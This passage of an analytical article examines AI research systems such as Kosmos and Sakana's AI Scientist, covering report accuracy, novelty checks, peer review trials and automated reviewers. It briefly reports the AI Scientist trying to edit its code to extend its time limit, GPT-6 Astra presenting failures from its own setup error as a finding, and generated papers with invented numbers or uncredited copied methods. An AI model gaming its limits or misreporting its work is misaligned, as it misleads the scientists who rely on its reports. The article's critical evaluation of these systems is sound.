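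A scientist gives Kosmos a data set and a broad objective. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some searching the literature and some analysing the data, and adds summaries of the results to the world model. It then uses the world model to choose the next tasks. If one agent reads about a gene, another can look for that gene in the data during the next cycle. In a run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and performs 166 data analyses on average. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

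Rodriques, Hinks, and their colleagues and academic collaborators credit Kosmos with seven discoveries in their technical report. Three repeat findings that people had already made. In one, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded, as the original researchers had, that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. Its estimates of how much the main chemicals had changed matched theirs almost perfectly, but both came from the same measurements, so this mostly confirms that Kosmos did the calculations correctly. Reaching the same explanation is more impressive, although Kosmos also tried to rule out an alternative when the data could not settle whether it was true.

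One finding, about the wiring of neurons, had appeared in a preprint before the training cutoff of the language models in Kosmos, so the models may have learned it in training. The most ambitious of the four new findings concerns ageing. Kosmos found that as mice age, genes that help hide an "eat me" signal from the brain's immune cells become less active in neurons from a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. The team saw a similar decline in separate human data. At the launch, Edison was still testing the idea in the laboratory.

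### The accuracy of its reports

Edison asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists did not see Kosmos's code or citations. They marked a statement as supported if their own analysis or search agreed with it, and as refuted if it did not. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Edison published.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
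|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A synthesis statement interprets data and literature together. These statements are the reason a scientist would run Kosmos, and eight of the 19 were wrong. With so few statements, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. In their launch post, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" were accurate, but most of the 102 statements reported a calculation or a published fact. The evaluators' marks also don't measure importance, so a true but trivial statement counted as much as a discovery.

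### The six-month claim

Edison says that one run of Kosmos does about six months of a scientist's work. The figure comes from a survey of seven scientists who had supplied research objectives and received the results. Edison asked how long they would have taken to reach the same conclusions, and their answers averaged 6.14 months. People who have just read a conclusion cannot easily judge how long they would have needed to reach it. Their estimates also leave out the time needed to find out which conclusions are wrong.

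Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offer a tally as a check. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each takes 375 hours, and doing 166 analyses at two hours each takes 332. The total is 707 hours, or about 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. This tally measures effort rather than value. A good researcher would skip most of the papers and abandon many of the analyses early, and if Kosmos read twice as many irrelevant papers, the total would rise.

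Their other check is more persuasive. The three findings that Kosmos reproduced had each taken people about four months, though Rodriques and Hinks concede that they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on that work. In the mouse study, people had also designed the experiment and collected the data before Kosmos began.

In the survey, longer runs produced more, which Edison presented as a scaling law. Quadrupling the cycles from five to 20 roughly doubled the estimated months of work. Rodriques and Hinks warned that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes", following patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs make this more likely. They expected that very long runs might eventually become less valuable. They often ran Kosmos several times on one objective. A run cost $200 at launch.

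By May 2026 the advertising no longer included these warnings. *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) claimed that Kosmos can complete "6 months of research in a single day with 80% reproducibility", presenting the survey estimate as an established ability. "Reproducibility" is also the wrong word for the 79.4% figure, which includes statements that evaluators only looked up in the literature.

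### An outside audit in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on radiation and cancer. They turned each hypothesis into a simple statistical test, then repeated the test with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets. If random genes did just as well, Kosmos had probably not found anything special.

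Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, which is too strong. With four cell lines, a perfect ranking in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so the data could hardly have settled the question. The more serious criticism is that Kosmos presented a pattern in four data points as an interesting discovery.

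Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation would predict how breast cancer cells responded to it. OGT did no better than many other genes, as 34% of random genes matched its correlation. CDO1's correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery, but they tested it on the same data that Kosmos had used. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through all the genes, CDO1 would be expected to rank near the top, and about 75 of the roughly 19,000 human genes would do as well. A test on new cell lines would be far more convincing.

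Kosmos had also proposed a set of 12 genes to predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, a score based on these genes correctly predicted which of two patients would relapse first about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Fewer than 2% of random gene sets did as well, but 37% did at least as well when measured by the difference in risk between patients with high and low scores. The 12 genes may only reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, which many sets of genes can do. Nusrat and Nusrat judged this result ambiguous.

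Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. The audit is more useful for showing that Kosmos gave weak correlations fluent explanations based on real biology. Its prose did not distinguish the CDO1 claim from the p53 claim, and a radiation biologist would have found both plausible.

### More hypotheses than experiments

Scientists outside the two companies tend to accept that these systems save time on reading and analysis, but doubt that discoveries will speed up as much. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, grants that Robin and Google's similar Co-Scientist did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months. Kording told Tran that removing people from research entirely was "a big dream" that might be premature. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed several AI scientists' findings, but describes the full loop, from hypothesis to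 experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal"; Robin completed it twice, for one disease.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report a September survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about AI tools in general. On average, the scientists thought that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted more help checking what AI produces.

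Most of the researchers behind the survey work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI, and the hours are the scientists' own estimates, a weakness it shares with Edison's survey. The answer about backlogs is less flattering to AI, so it is harder to dismiss as promotion. A longer list of hypotheses can be useful if it gives scientists better ones to choose from, but somebody still has to test them. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery remains constrained by tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at". Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Robin's first preprint added to the backlog, with hypotheses for ten more diseases and no laboratory results for any of them.

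## Peer review and outside replication: Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist in August 2024, together with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Robin needed people at a laboratory bench to test its drugs, but the AI Scientist runs all its experiments on a computer. It can therefore go from an idea to a finished paper, which outsiders can judge like any other.

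### How the 2024 version worked

The user gives The AI Scientist a template, a working program that runs a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. A language model prompted to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" then proposes variations on the experiment. For each idea, it writes a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and gives scores from one to ten for interest, novelty and feasibility.

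The model then checks whether each idea is new. It searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, reading the abstracts of the top ten results each time, and drops any idea that closely resembles an existing paper. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments for each remaining idea. If a program crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. The system keeps notes on the results, fills in a blank conference paper section by section, and searches for works to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer, also a language model, scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

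Sakana put the cost at about $15 per paper and said that the system's own automated reviewer had "near-human accuracy". The main evidence for the papers' quality came from this reviewer, which rated some papers produced with the best language models a "Weak Accept" for a top conference.

Sakana also listed serious faults in the AI Scientist. It could not see its own charts, sometimes implemented its ideas wrongly or compared them unfairly with existing methods, and had trouble judging which of two numbers was larger. When some experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana left open whether such a system could ever propose an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

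### The test by Beel, Kan and Baumgart

Some of the warmest early praise for the AI Scientist came from people who had not run it. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, did the coding, and the template used one small set of film ratings. The team supplied two starting ideas, and the system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, added ten.

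Five of the 12 experiments (42%) never ran because of coding errors, and some of the others were worthless. One tested e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by evaluating a model on fewer splits of the data than usual. The plan was to try two, three, four and five splits, but the program used two every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The results made e-fold look more accurate than the standard method, which is impossible by design. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

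The seven experiments that ran produced seven papers, with a median of five references. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and unfinished sections included the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed their most serious faults. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers written by people, half of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the human reviewers had rejected.

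Even so, Beel and colleagues called the system "a significant leap forward in research automation". The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about three and a half hours of human work, not counting installation. The team estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write something similar. They compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, and warned that an instructor who didn't check the code might give them a passing grade. They regarded most of the faults as technical problems that better models would solve.

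The study covered one topic, one data set and one template, so the 42% failure rate is a rough guide at best. A more experienced programmer might have written a template that led to fewer failures, but the template is less likely to explain how the system judged novelty.

### Why the novelty check failed

The AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known technique in which a model learns from small groups of examples at a time. Another was e-fold cross-validation, one of the two ideas the team had supplied. Beel and Baumgart had themselves published papers on it in 2024. Those papers use the same name and are listed on Semantic Scholar, so a search for the name should have found them. The system had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials, so the label was not automatic.

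An old idea under a new name is much harder to catch. Showing that an idea is new requires ruling out every earlier statement of it, but a keyword search covers only the words the searcher thought of. Sakana's prompt included the advice that a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or authors, which doesn't help with unfamiliar papers. Sakana also told the model to call an idea novel if it had searched sufficiently and found no overlap, so a poor search can lead to the same verdict as a new idea. PaperQA2 reads full texts and follows citations, which would catch some of these cases, but people can also disagree about how large a step counts as new, as they did over Robin.

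Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how much borrowed work gets past such checks. They gave 13 experts 50 machine-written proposals and papers, including ten that Sakana had showcased, and told them to assume each one copied earlier work and look for the source. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the method matched earlier work step by step or took a large part of it without credit, and the earlier authors confirmed this. Three of the 12 were Sakana's showcase papers. The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached.

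One proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what a 2023 paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of its method matched the paper's too. Experts in a previous study had rated proposals from the same system as more novel than proposals by people, without noticing the source of this one. Gupta and Pruthi think the experts missed it because they were scoring novelty and feasibility and had no reason to suspect copying.

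People who are told to look for copying will find more of it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points out of five. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. It is better evidence that the automated checks miss copying, because the closest copies had all passed such a check.

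Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and tested whether language models could detect the copying.

| What the model had besides the proposal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when given the original, but they often failed to find the original. Gupta and Pruthi tested Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, on 36 copies, and neither detected any of them.

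Suppose half of a system's ideas are old, and its novelty check catches 51% of the old ones and never rejects a new one. Out of 100 ideas, 50 new ones and about 24 old ones would pass, so about a third of the ideas labelled novel would be old. The actual share of old ideas among those that pass depends on how many of the system's ideas are old, which nobody knows.

### The workshop trial

The next version of The AI Scientist needs only a broad topic. It writes its own code, tries many variants of an experiment in parallel and builds on the best ones, while a model that can read images checks the charts. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones.

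One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The successful paper proposed a way to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways and reported unexpected obstacles, which suited a workshop that welcomes negative results. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, so it was not published, despite the title of Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The organisers never made a final decision, and Sakana acknowledged that they could in theory have rejected the paper. According to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

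Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising results at each stage and chose which three papers to submit. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have written the same papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good paper among the rest. The one-in-three success rate also applies only to the system's best work.

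The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three typical submissions. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well as The AI Scientist. The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference. Among other errors, the system had credited a famous network design from 1997 to the wrong researcher.

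Passing the workshop's review shows that The AI Scientist can write a paper that specialists find coherent and worth discussing as preliminary work. It is weaker evidence that the results are correct, because reviewers rarely rerun experiments. It is even weaker evidence that the ideas are new, given how easily experts missed the source of the resonance graph.

Other companies report similar or better results. Intology says that a paper by its system Zochi passed peer review for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, although people verified the results and dealt with the reviewers.

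### The automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues published their account of both versions in *Nature* in March 2026. It describes a new automated reviewer, which writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. They compared its decisions with ICLR's on real submissions. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

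Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

| | Human committees | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

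The 2025 column is the fairest test, because the model cannot have seen those decisions in training. Sakana AI concluded that the reviewer "matches human performance", but although its average was similar to that of human committees, it made the opposite mistake. Human committees rejected many papers that another committee liked, while the automated reviewer would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Accepting bad papers is the more harmful mistake when screening large numbers of machine-written ones. Lu and colleagues say that the comparison "is not exact", because the two conferences received different papers. The reviewer that Beel and colleagues tested instead rejected nearly everything.

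A lenient reviewer may still rank papers in the right order, and the *Nature* paper's forecast depends on that ranking. Papers scored higher when they were written with newer language models or when the system ran more experiments, and Lu and colleagues infer that future versions will be much more capable. They may be right, but newer models also write better prose, and a reviewer that reads only the finished paper could mistake good writing for good research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that a similar tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

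### Critics and Clune's reply

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach was "agentic and without any real novelty". She was criticizing the engineering, which links existing language models in a sequence, and the resulting papers could still contain new ideas.

Jeff Clune, who led the project, agreed that the papers "are okay but not great". He thought that some of the ideas were truly creative but that the system had executed them poorly. Gupta and Pruthi's results are a reason to treat that impression with caution, since a copied idea can seem creative to an expert who hasn't seen the original.

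Clune estimated that a passable paper now takes 15 hours and costs about $140. He expects reviewers to have to deal with "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term. Later, he expects AI systems to be far better at science than people. Liakata expects people to keep scrutinising and contributing to the work.

### What newer models have changed

The systems that Beel, Gupta and their colleagues tested ran on models from 2024. Today's models write much better code, so their experiments would probably crash far less often, and better search agents would probably find more of the disguised papers.

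Any general claim that AI cannot produce new knowledge is also out of date, because AI models have since proved major open results in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped with long-open mathematical problems. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

These results are unusually good evidence of novelty because specialists have already done most of the searching for earlier solutions. A famous problem counts as open only while nobody in the field knows of a solution, and specialists can check a proof line by line. But anyone working on an open problem starts with a question already chosen, while The AI Scientist has to choose its own and then find out whether anyone has answered it.

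A test closer to The AI Scientist's own task gave less encouraging results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that their models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So far the test covers only one technique, and agents may come closer on others.

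Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The AI Scientist had made the same kind of mistake with e-fold cross-validation, drawing a conclusion from an experiment it had set up wrongly.

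*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but a much larger study the same month had a similar result. It followed 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories and, according to *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026), found that they did rigorous research but still needed human guidance.
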